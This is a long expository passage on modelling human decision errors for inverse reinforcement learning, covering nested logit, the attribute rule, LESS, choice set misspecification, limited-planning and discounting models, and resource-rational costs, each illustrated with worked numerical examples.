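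If the two buses form one nest and the car another, and all three are equally good, the share of people who drive is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is 33% for λ = 1, 41% for λ = 0.5 and close to 50% for λ near 0. Lowering λ also makes people more sensitive to differences within a nest, where the inverse temperature is effectively β/λ. If the red bus is better than the blue one by 1, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, 88% of bus passengers take the red one, compared with 73% under the softmax.

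The modeller has to decide what belongs in which nest. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, instead treat similarity as something to learn from choices. In their attribute rule, a person first picks an attribute and then picks an option that has it. The probability of choosing option s from a menu is

P(s) = Σ (wₓ / W) · (ηₓ(s) / Nₓ),

where the sum runs over the attributes x that s has. Here wₓ is the value of attribute x, and W is the total value of all attributes present on the menu. The intensity ηₓ(s) measures how strongly s has attribute x, and Nₓ adds up that intensity over the menu. If no two options share an attribute, the rule reduces to Luce's.

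For example, let "bus" have value 3 and "train" value 2. With one bus and one train, the bus gets 60%. With three buses, the buses split that 60% evenly, at 20% each, and the train keeps its 40%. Luce's rule, with a value of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, would cut the train's share to 2/11, or 18%.

The rule can also handle options that partly overlap. Gul and colleagues describe three airlines. One serves two equally attractive destinations, and the other two each serve a different one of those destinations. The larger airline gets 75% of travellers when it competes with only one rival, because it gets everyone who picks the destination only it serves and half of the rest. It gets 50% when it competes with both. Luce's rule would have to predict 60% in that case, because it holds the odds against each rival at 3 to 1.

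Gul and colleagues stress that attributes belong to the chooser, not the objects. To someone who cares about colour, a red bus and a blue bus aren't duplicates. Gul and colleagues prove that choices determine the attributes and their values (up to scale), but only in a setting they call strongly rich, where each attribute has several options that have that attribute and no other. With a short menu, several sets of attributes can fit the same choices.

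Neither repair shows whether people who vary their choices are making mistakes. Gul and colleagues prove that the choices produced by every attribute rule could also come from someone who always takes the best option under a randomly drawn utility, as in the economists' reading of the softmax.

### From buses to trajectories

When a robot watches somebody move an arm or cross a room, the person's possible trajectories form a continuum, and each has close neighbours. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) adapts the attribute rule to this case in a model called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

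One model represents each trajectory ξ by a list of features, φ(ξ), such as its length and its distance from an obstacle, and assumes that reward depends only on these features. It treats the whole list as the trajectory's single attribute, with value exp(R(φ(ξ))). Trajectories with identical features share one attribute, so they split its probability equally. If three trajectories have the same features, each one's exponentiated reward is divided by 3.

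Exact matches are rare when features are continuous, so Bobu and colleagues replace the count of identical trajectories with a sum of similarities:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / D(ξ), where D(ξ) = Σ s(φ(ξ), ξ′).

The sum runs over all available trajectories ξ′, and becomes an integral when there is a continuum of them. D is therefore the density of trajectories around ξ in the space of features. The similarity s is a bell curve,

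s(φ(ξ), ξ′) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / (2σ²)),

which is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls as they differ. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

The bandwidth matters a lot in the bus example. Suppose the two buses are 1 unit apart in feature space, the car is 10 units from each, and all three are equally good.

| Bandwidth σ | Share of drivers under LESS |
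|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 33% |

The correction works only when the bandwidth is larger than the distance between options within a group and smaller than the distance between groups. If the bandwidth is very small, the two buses count as different options, and if it is very large, the car counts as similar to the buses. In both cases every option has the same density, so the model reduces to Boltzmann noise.

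Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ by maximising the likelihood of a sample of trajectories under the density estimate. Their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the best σ would be zero unless that term is left out, as is common in density estimation. Either way, σ depends on the available trajectories and not on people's choices, so the procedure doesn't test whether people group trajectories in the same way.

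### Three routes on the right

To test the model on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. Each participant saw one of two menus of routes and chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control menu had mirror-image left and right routes, plus a longer route through the obstacle that served as the attention check. The other menu added two more routes on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original right route.

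With the control menu, 47.5% chose left. Bobu and colleagues used this figure to account for any general preference for one side. If the new routes are worth the same as the old right-hand one, Boltzmann noise predicts that the share choosing left will fall to 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525), or 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%.

A chi-square test rejected the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). Only 37 people saw the larger menu, so the 41% is 15 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 57%. With so few people, the failure to reject LESS is weak evidence that it is right. Nested logit with λ ≈ 0.26 would match the observed share exactly, but it would have the advantage of λ being fitted to that share.

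Bobu and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test to estimate how far a prediction might still be from the truth. Converted into percentage points, their results show that the LESS prediction for left could be off by up to about 15 points and the Boltzmann prediction by up to about 28.

The evidence against Boltzmann noise is also weaker than the first test suggests, because that test treats the 47.5% as exact when it comes from only 40 people. A test on the log odds that allows for sampling error in both groups, which is not in the paper, gives p ≈ 0.08 for Boltzmann noise and 0.5 for LESS. The data favour LESS, but a larger study could change that conclusion.

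Bobu and colleagues also set the density to 1 on the left and 3 on the right instead of calculating it with the similarity kernel. They therefore tested the idea that people treat the right-hand routes as one option, but not the formula for measuring similarity. Participants somewhat preferred one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

### Inferring rewards with LESS

Bobu and colleagues next asked whether LESS improves inference about rewards. In a simulated grid with two objects, they generated demonstrations from eight reward functions, which differed in whether the walker wanted to be near each object or far from it. They drew 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from Boltzmann noise, then ran inference with both models on each set.

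On average, each method gave more probability to the true reward function when the demonstrations came from its own model. One would expect this of any two models, and it supports LESS only to the extent that people choose as LESS describes. For some of the eight reward functions, the wrong model did better.

In one of these exceptions, most of the demonstrated trajectories kept away from both objects and lay in a sparse region, while two passed near the lower object and lay in a denser one. Boltzmann inference learns much more from a demonstration with few similar alternatives than from one with many, because the alternatives compete with it in the denominator. It therefore gave those two trajectories almost no weight and concluded, confidently and correctly, that the walker wanted to avoid both objects. LESS left it uncertain whether the walker wanted to avoid both or was indifferent to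 the lower one. Had those two trajectories been in the sparse region instead, Boltzmann inference would have been confidently wrong.

In another simulation, the walkers grouped paths by each path's average position on the grid, a feature the observer lacked. LESS still did better than Boltzmann inference. Bobu and colleagues caution that a missing feature could in principle make every path distinct to the walker, and the walker's behaviour would then approach Boltzmann noise.

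Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop and away from the person's body. Such an arm has too many possible paths to list, so the observer has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of paths. They drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 paths to 1,000, and measured how much the inferred rewards changed from sample to sample.

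In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than Boltzmann inference with 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the two methods did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the third task, the methods differed significantly only with 1,000 paths. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was the less consistent method. They suggest that, with pooled data, a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate Boltzmann inference, whichever paths are sampled.

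A method can be consistent without being accurate, since an observer who ignored the demonstrations and always gave the same answer would be perfectly consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment can't show which method came closer to them.

### A crowded option or a disliked one

On a single fixed menu, LESS and Boltzmann noise fit any set of choices equally well. Dividing by D is the same as subtracting its logarithm inside the exponential:

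exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ) = exp(R(ξ) − log D(ξ)).

A person who follows LESS with reward R therefore behaves exactly like one who follows Boltzmann noise with the same β and reward R − (log D)/β, even though the first is spreading her choices over options she sees as duplicates and the second likes unusual options. Like the base measure in Laidlaw and Dragan's model, the factor 1/D is a weight on each option that a change in reward can cancel.

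In the user study, the choice of model changes which side people appear to prefer. Suppose an observer sees only the larger menu, where 41% chose left and the other 59% split among three right-hand routes. A Boltzmann observer who treats those routes as equally good compares 41% with 19.7% and infers that left is better by log(41 / 19.7) ≈ 0.73. A LESS observer who sets the density on the right to 3 subtracts log 3 ≈ 1.10 from that and infers that left is worse by about 0.36.

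On the control menu, where the density is the same on both sides, both observers infer that left is worse by 0.10. If people value the two routes the same way on both menus, the inferred value of left should not change with the menu. The Boltzmann observer's estimate rises by 0.83, whereas the LESS observer's falls by only 0.26, so the comparison favors LESS. The assumption would fail for someone who enjoys taking the route that stands out, because their rewards would depend on the menu.

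Another way to tell the two models apart is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Suppose people care only about path length and avoiding the obstacle, so left and right must be worth the same. Boltzmann noise predicts 25% for left on the larger menu and LESS predicts 50%, and no adjustment to the reward can make these predictions match. But if the reward may also depend on the side, a bonus of 1.10 for going left lets Boltzmann noise predict 50% as well. Bobu and colleagues needed a control menu because they couldn't rule out a preference for one side.

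For a given menu, the density of a trajectory in LESS depends only on its features, so R − log D is also a function of the features. An observer who allows any such function as a reward, for instance by using a neural network, can't distinguish the models on one menu. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of features usually helps, because log D is rarely such a sum.

Once the menu and the form of the reward are fixed, the observer's conclusion depends on the similarity measure. Suppose each pair of right-hand routes has similarity κ, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and left has similarity 0 to all of them. The density on the right is 1 + 2κ, and the inferred advantage of left is 0.73 − log(1 + 2κ). The observer will conclude that people prefer left if κ is below about 0.54 and right if it is above. The observer cannot learn κ from choices on this menu.

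LESS offers some protection against an arbitrary list of options. If the observer had listed 30 near-identical routes on the right, and 59% of people had still gone right, Boltzmann inference would estimate the advantage of left at about 3.0 instead of 0.73. LESS would estimate it at −0.36 in both cases, as long as its kernel treated the routes as duplicates. But LESS can't correct a list that contains options the person never considered.

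### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices or fewer peanuts. She has no chance of choosing an option she never considers, so an observer who includes it in her choice set will mistake her oversight for a strong dislike.

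To measure the damage from assuming the wrong choice set, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who crossed grids and wanted to avoid lava. Each person chose the best path from one set, while the robot assumed the person had chosen, with Boltzmann noise, from a different set. The robot inferred rewards from the choice and acted on them. Regret is the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

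| Robot's assumed choice set, compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

Each mean comes from 24 cases. The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to what it did. But the worst case in the last row had a regret of 24.7.

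The small averages in the first two rows reflect a theorem. Suppose a person would choose the same path from either of two sets. Swapping the set she really has with the set the robot assumes reverses the sign of the regret, so if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. But a particular robot may always err in the same direction, in which case its regret need not average to zero.

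The worst results occur when the person picks the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one example, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained that path and several others that were shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. This can't happen if the robot's set includes everything the person could choose and she had at least two paths of different value, because the set would then contain a path she rejected that was worse than the one she took.

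For this reason, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards large choice sets, but their own examples show the risk. The robot in the peanut shop assumed too large a set, and so did a robot in a further experiment. There, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's assumed set also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The extra path caused a regret of 0.67, because the robot took the person's walk through lava as a rejection of the safer path. A large set is fairly safe when the person could have chosen the best option in it, but an observer who doesn't know her preferences can't easily check this.

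Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could look for choices that seem implausible given the assumed choice set, then check that set with the person. In the shop, the robot could ask whether she saw the cheaper pack, since watching her buy the flashy one again wouldn't show whether she had.

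## What changes if mistakes come from limited planning?

A shopper can miss a cheaper pack of peanuts because she never sees it, and she can miss a good plan because it takes many steps and she stops thinking before she finds it. In models of limited planning, the agent searches possible sequences of actions until its planning budget runs out, then acts on the best sequence it has found. The budget might be the number of steps the agent looks ahead or the number of positions it examines.

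Unlike models with action-level Boltzmann noise, limited-planning models let mistakes depend on how hard the best option is to find. A commuter who does only a limited search for routes rarely makes a mistake when the best route is easy to find, but she may miss it every day when it is hard to find.

### A prize she can't find or doesn't want

Suppose a walker enters a maze with a blue prize, worth 3 to her, two steps to the left. An orange prize lies six steps to the right behind a series of forks, so she may have to examine 65 squares to find it if she starts with the nearest ones. She takes the blue prize. Perhaps the orange one is worth 10 to her and she stopped searching too soon, or perhaps she has no use for it. The example adapts an illustration by Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, but the numbers here and in later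 variations are not theirs.

Assume that she examines either 20 squares or 200 and that anything she hasn't found counts as zero. She then chooses a direction by a softmax over what she has found, with β = 1. The table gives her chance of taking the blue prize.

| | Examines 20 squares | Examines 200 squares |
|---|---|---|
| Orange is worth 10 to her | 95.3% | 0.1% |
| Orange is worth 0 to her | 95.3% | 95.3% |

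Three of the four explanations predict the same behavior in this maze, because a prize she hasn't found and a prize she doesn't want both count as zero. If all four were equally likely beforehand, her choice lowers the probability that she wants the orange prize from 50% to 33%. An observer who assumes a full search would use only the right-hand column and conclude, at odds of about 1,000 to 1, that she doesn't want it.

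If her budget never changes, the observer learns almost nothing from watching her take the blue prize again. The observer's conclusion then depends on how common short searches are. If a share s of the people who want the orange prize examine only 20 squares, the probability that she wants it settles at s/(1 + s). That is 9% for s = 0.1, 33% for s = 0.5 and 47% for s = 0.9.

The observer can change the maze to find out whether the walker took the blue prize because she prefers it or because her search was too short to find the orange one. Suppose the observer blocks the side passages and leaves a straight corridor to the orange prize. It is still six steps away, but the walker now has to examine only eight squares to find both prizes. If she takes the orange one, the probability that she wants it rises to 91%, and a short search becomes the most likely explanation of her earlier choice. If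 she takes the blue one again, the probability drops below 0.1%. The observer has then learned her tastes but not her search budget, because a walker who doesn't want the orange prize behaves the same way with either budget.

The observer could have moved the orange prize closer instead, but then a walker who dislikes walking might have switched just to walk less. Jacob and colleagues likewise compare two scenes that differ in how hard the best path is to find but not in how good that path is. A Boltzmann noise model has to predict the same behaviour in both.

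The test works only if she searches the same way both times. Suppose she always checks the left side first and takes any prize worth at least 2. She will take the blue prize in both mazes, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she doesn't want the orange one, however much she would have liked it. The same happens if she is tired on her second visit and examines only two squares.

### Adding up over possible budgets

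Jacob and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method, the latent inference budget model. "Latent" means that the observer never sees the budget. Each agent has its own distribution over budgets and draws a new budget b before every action. The probability of an action is therefore a sum over budgets,

P(a | s) = Σ p(b) · P(a | s, R, b),

where p(b) is the agent's chance of drawing budget b and the last term is the chance that a search of that length, with reward function R, ends in action a. The observer looks for the reward function and the budget distributions that together make the recorded actions most probable, given any prior beliefs about them.

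Repeated observation is more useful than it was in the maze if the walker draws a new planning budget on each visit. Suppose a walker who wants the orange prize examines 200 squares on 20% of her visits and 20 squares on the rest. She takes the blue prize on 76% of visits, while a walker with no use for the orange prize takes blue on 95%. Ten blue prizes in a row then favour the explanation that the walker has no use for the orange prize by 9 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 if her budget is fixed but unknown.

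To sum over budgets, the observer needs the search's result for each possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for each one by using anytime algorithms, which give a usable answer whenever they are interrupted. Each intermediate result takes only a small, fixed amount of work to compute from the previous one, so a search that looks 20 steps ahead also produces the results of every shorter search. If each step takes one unit of computation, this single run takes 20 units, while running the 20 searches separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210.

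The first test of the method used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. They valued positions at the edge of their search with a formula based on each exit's reward and distance. The observer knew the search procedure and the form of this formula and had to infer the rewards and the budgets.

The budget model predicted the next move correctly in 44% of new positions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted noise level and 16% for a search with a fixed depth of 20. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted noise levels did not differ significantly between agents.

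The comparison favors the budget model, because it used the same planner that had generated the data. The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline. It did worse than guessing among the four directions, which would be right at least 25% of the time. Because the inferred budgets were nearly perfect, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards, but they don't directly measure how well the method recovers rewards. So even when the observer knew the true planner, the method inferred the agents' planning budgets better than their rewards.

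### People describing colours and playing chess

The other two tests used human data. In a colour game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. If two are shades of purple, a careful speaker may call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret or choose words. The data covered 46,994 rounds of the game, and the task was to predict the target colour from the speaker's words.

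When Jacob and colleagues fitted a budget distribution to each level of player skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they fitted one to each level of difficulty instead, the budget model was less accurate, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A model with no such reasoning scored 83.3%. The inferred budgets were still plausible, so plausible budgets don't guarantee better predictions of behaviour. The weakest players seemed to use words literally, and the stronger ones seemed to reason about the listener some of the time.

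In chess, the budget is the number of positions that a standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, examines before a move. In the rival model, the length of the search was fixed, and a fitted parameter set how closely the search followed the player's likely first instincts.

| How players were grouped | Budget model | Fitted search parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
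| Opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% |

These figures are the share of moves that each model predicted correctly. A network that imitated human moves without any search scored 42.06%, so most of the gain came from adding a search and little from fitting its length. With about 12,000 test moves, the sampling error on each figure is about half a percentage point, as large as the gaps between the models. Comparing the models move by move would be more precise.

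The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if they measure how much people think. The link with the opponent's rating may partly reflect the player's own skill, since chess sites tend to pair people of similar strength.

The chess test doesn't show that the method can separate desire from ability, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win. They trained one value function, an estimate of how good each position is, on about six million moves and kept it fixed while they fitted the budgets. If some players had preferred exciting games to safe wins, the model could have represented that preference only as an unusual search.

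### Carrying out half a plan

An agent with a small planning budget may find only the first part of a route to its goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent carries out that part and plans again when it finishes or when something unexpected happens.

Each time the agent plans, it draws a random budget that limits how many states it can examine. In the main experiments, it has a 5% chance of considering giving up after each state, and it stops searching the second time this happens. The average budget is 38 states, and very short and very long searches are rare. The search is also random. The agent usually examines the states that seem to lie on the shortest path to the goal, judging by the distance so far plus a rough estimate of the distance remaining, but it sometimes examines others. When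 the budget runs out, it walks to the last state it selected.

The randomness therefore affects the plan rather than each step. Suppose an agent walks past a key, finds a locked door and turns back. Under Boltzmann noise, each step back is a separate, fairly likely mistake, so an observer is slow to revise the goal it has inferred. If the agent is carrying out plans, turning back marks the start of a new plan, and the observer can infer that plan's goal from a few steps.

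Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers an agent's goal by keeping a set of guesses, called particles, that each combine a possible goal with a possible plan. As the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to particles whose plans match its movements, discards those that don't, and occasionally proposes new goals or new plans from the point where a particle went wrong. If a particle's plan runs out, the observer runs the search again for that particle only. This saves a lot of computation compared with a Boltzmann observer, which has to find the best action in every state for every possible goal before it can start.

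In one example, an agent wants a blue gem but uses its key on the first door in the way and can no longer reach any gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner that underestimates the obstacles would head straight for it. An observer model that assumes Boltzmann noise in the agent's actions favours the red gem, and its estimate stops changing once every gem is out of reach.

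Eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals in ten such episodes, six of which involved a poor or failed plan. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. This is evidence about how people explain each other's behaviour, but it doesn't show that people plan this way themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy on simulated agents in four tasks. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of an episode.

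| Task | Possible goals | Inverse plan search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance access to the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Detecting attacks on servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann method did no better than guessing in the gem and server tasks because its calculations didn't converge. To correct for this, the researchers built a version that concentrated its calculations on the states in the test episodes, which no observer could know in advance. By this stage of an episode, that version beat inverse plan search in every task. Early on, inverse plan search did better in three of the four tasks. In the gem task, it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of an episode, compared with 44% for the modified Boltzmann version. Much of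 inverse plan search's advantage over the ordinary Boltzmann method therefore came from needing less computation, and its better model of mistakes mattered most when the observer had seen little behaviour.

In this test, the agents' poor plans came from the same planner, with the same settings, that the observer assumed. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed the simulated agents' way of estimating distance but not the observer's, accuracy in the block task fell from 87% to 43%. They attribute such drops partly to very random behaviour, which is hard for anyone to interpret. In the gem task, giving the agents a better estimate raised accuracy from 73% to 90%.

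They also collected 30 episodes from each of five people. The method ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem task and 73% in the block task. These are good results for a planner not fitted to people. But they tested only their own method on these episodes, so the results don't show whether Boltzmann noise would have done worse. The observer also chose from a short list of goals and didn't have to work out how much a person valued each one.

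### A planner who misjudges her future self

Someone can also search thoroughly and still make a plan that she won't follow. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer an agent's preferences together with her false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how strongly she favours the present. With k = 1 and one step per day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110 and then switches to the $100 as the day approaches.

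In their main example, Alice passes one branch of a donut chain, heads towards a vegetarian café, and then stops at another branch on the way. If she had only wanted a donut, she would have gone to the closer branch. Suppose the café is worth 20 to her and a donut 11, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to get there. At the start, the café is eight steps away and the closer donut shop five, so she values them at 20/9 ≈ 2.2 and 11/6 ≈ 1.8 and sets out for the café. When she is one step from the second donut shop and three from the café, she values the donut at 11/2 = 5.5 and the café at 20/4 = 5, so she stops for the donut.

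Evans and colleagues call Alice a naive planner because she expects her future self to stick to the plan. A sophisticated planner would foresee the temptation. If a nine-step detour avoided the second shop, she would take it, because the café would still be worth 20/10 = 2.0 to her by that route.

With these distances and k = 1, Alice's walk reveals more about her preferences than a straightforward trip to the café would. If she doesn't err at random, the café must be worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much as a donut. She wouldn't have set out for the café if it were worth less, or stopped on the way if it were worth more. But the range depends on k, and with k = 3 it is about 1.6 to 2.5. Evans and colleagues therefore infer the preferences, beliefs, discounting, type of planner and noise level together. They define a grid of possible agents, give each the same starting probability, and calculate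 how well each one explains the actions.

In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, when she took a detour past the donuts. The model gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 27 (54%) judged that she preferred the café, which is too few to rule out an even split. The closeness of the two percentages is also weak evidence that the model matches how people reason, because 59% is a probability from one model and 54% is a share of people.

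The other experiments suggest that people's explanations depend on what else they know. When 120 people had seen evidence that the person preferred the café, they rated temptation the best explanation of a walk like Alice's. Without that evidence, people more often suggested that she didn't know about the closer shop or liked the second one better. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences, and that researchers need a better standard than human judgement for testing such inferences.

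### Short-sighted or impatient?

A person who ignores a distant prize may be impatient, which we might treat as part of what she wants, or she may be bad at judging distant prizes. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that both can lead to the same choices. Their agents are perfectly patient but forecast the future with random errors, so they sensibly adjust each forecast towards what they expected beforehand. Suppose the walker expected the orange prize to be worth nothing and gives her forecast a weight of only 20%. She then values a prize worth 10 at 2 on average, as if she discounted the future. The difference matters for helping her, because a better forecast could change a patient walker's choice but might not change an impatient walker's.

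Impatience is easier to distinguish from a search that stops short. Suppose an impatient walker multiplies rewards by 0.7 for each step of delay. The blue prize is then worth 1.47 to her and the orange one 1.18, so she takes blue. If the observer raises the orange prize to 15, it is worth 1.76 to her and she switches. A walker who never examines that part of the maze won't switch, however large the prize. The straight corridor instead helps the limited searcher find the prize, without bringing it any closer for the impatient walker.

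Comparing several people can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates, and finds that the rates and the reward function can both be identified in many applications. In the maze, if everyone has the same tastes and one walker takes the orange prize, the others must have been impatient or failed to find it. If tastes differ, her choice may show only that she likes orange more than they do.

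### The value of what she hasn't searched

A planner that stops early needs to estimate the value of what lies beyond its stopping point. The walker in the maze assumes that value is zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption for tasks where the only reward comes at the end, because a short-sighted agent would have no reason to prefer any direction until it was close to the goal. Their agents use an estimate of the distance to the goal instead.

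These estimates complicate the ambiguity that potential shaping creates, because shaping can change a limited planner's choices. In the footbridge example, suppose the commuter looks only one step ahead and counts everything beyond that as zero. If route C is worth 1 and the bridge is worth nothing in itself, she heads for the bridge on 27% of days. Shaping that adds 3 at the bridge and subtracts it afterwards wouldn't affect a full planner, but the short-sighted commuter counts only the added 3 and now heads for the bridge on 88% of days.

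Because she is short-sighted, an observer can use her choices to distinguish two reward functions that a full planner's choices could not separate. But she would also head for the bridge on 88% of days if she had the original rewards and a vague sense that the bridge was worth 3. The observer can therefore rule out shaping only if they know how she values what she hasn't searched.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, handle this with an assumption. They show that over a window of h steps from state s to state s′, shaping adds γʰΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the total reward. They set Φ to zero to keep this term out of the inferred reward function, and learn, for each planning depth, a separate estimate of what lies beyond the window.

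Kim and colleagues' method trains several policies that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. A router network learns how to mix these policies in each state, so the inferred planning depth can change from moment to moment. They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. It predicted actions in new episodes with 64.7% accuracy for road crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes an unlimited horizon.

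Some of this gain may have nothing to do with foresight, because the router learns directly from people's recorded actions which mixture predicts them best. It is also unclear how closely the inferred depth matches how far ahead a person looks. If the learned estimates of later value were exact, every depth would lead to the same policy, so the policies differ only because those estimates are imperfect. The inferred rewards were consistent with those from the standard method, which suggests that the new planner mainly improved predictions of behaviour and changed little about what people were inferred to want.

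Other recent work also specifies much of the planner in advance. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) use at most 100 steps of a simulated walker's behavior to recover how quickly it forgets, but their observer already knows how the environment works and what form the forgetting takes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) explores learning the planner from data instead, and warns that without any restriction on the planner, the reward function can't be determined even with infinite data.

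### When she looks further because more is at stake

People's planning budgets seem to vary with the situation. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure, stopped exploring a line of action when it began with a large loss, and adjusted how far ahead they planned to suit the task. An observer who measures someone's budget in one situation may therefore be wrong to rely on it in another.

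Suppose the walker wants the orange prize but examines only 20 squares on an ordinary visit. She takes the blue prize when the side passages are open and the orange one when they are bricked up, so the observer correctly infers that she probably wants the orange prize. To measure her budget more precisely, the observer reopens the passages, replaces the orange prize with cash worth 30 to her, and puts up a sign saying that there is cash somewhere in the maze. With that much at stake, she examines 200 squares and finds it. The observer, who assumes that her budget is the same on every visit, makes these inferences:

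| Latest observation | Probability that she wants the orange prize |
|---|---|
| Takes blue, passages open | 33% |
| Takes orange, passages bricked up | 91% |
| Finds the cash | 49% |
| Finds the cash again | 6% |

The observer reasons that if she can find the cash, she could have found the orange prize on her first visit, so she must have left it because she didn't want it. Her choice of orange in the straight corridor now looks like a mistake. The extra data has made the observer confident of the wrong answer, even though all her choices were consistent with wanting the orange prize.

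The observer can avoid this mistake by giving her one budget for visits with a sign and another for visits without one, just as Jacob and colleagues fit separate budgets to fast and slow chess games. The cash then provides no evidence about her ordinary budget, and the probability stays at 91%.

That solution works because the observer can see the sign. In most situations, the stakes depend on how much the walker wants the things she might find, which the observer is trying to learn. A walker who loves orange prizes may search harder in any maze that could contain one. If only 10% of such walkers stop at 20 squares, then taking the blue prize on an ordinary visit leaves a 9% chance that she wants the orange one, compared with 33% when budgets were independent of desires. To use her choices as evidence, the observer has to know how her desires affect her search. One way is to assume that she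 weighs the effort of searching further against the expected gain, so that her budget follows from her rewards.

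## What changes if mistakes are the best use of limited attention or memory?

A walker who weighs the effort of searching against what she might find is still maximising her expected reward minus the effort of thinking, attending or remembering needed to get it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and models of this kind are now called "resource-rational".

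An observer who makes this assumption avoids the fixed-budget observer's mistake about the orange prize. (Numbers in this section are illustrations unless attributed to a study.) Suppose the walker knows which prizes the maze holds but not where they are, and each square costs her 0.2 to examine. Once she has found the blue prize, worth 3, finding the orange one takes about 60 more squares. That would cost 12 and gain her only 7, so she stops. With the side passages bricked up, she needs only four more squares, at a cost of 0.8, so she looks. Cash worth 30 would gain her 27, so she looks for that too. A fixed cost per square therefore explains all three choices.

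The observer still learns only a range of values. If the cost per square is known to be 0.2, the orange prize must be worth between 3.8 and 15 to her. If the cost is unknown, it could be anything up to 0.45, and the prize could be worth between 3 and 30.

### The cost of leaving a default

Counting squares makes sense for a search, but many decisions have no obvious unit of effort. A more general approach starts from the agent's default policy, d, and charges her for departing from it. She can choose any probabilities π(a) for her actions, and she maximises

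Σ π(a) · Q(a) − (1/β) · Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / d(a)).

The first sum is the average value of her choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her policy and the default, which is zero if she follows the default and grows as she moves away from it. Each unit of divergence lowers the objective by 1/β.

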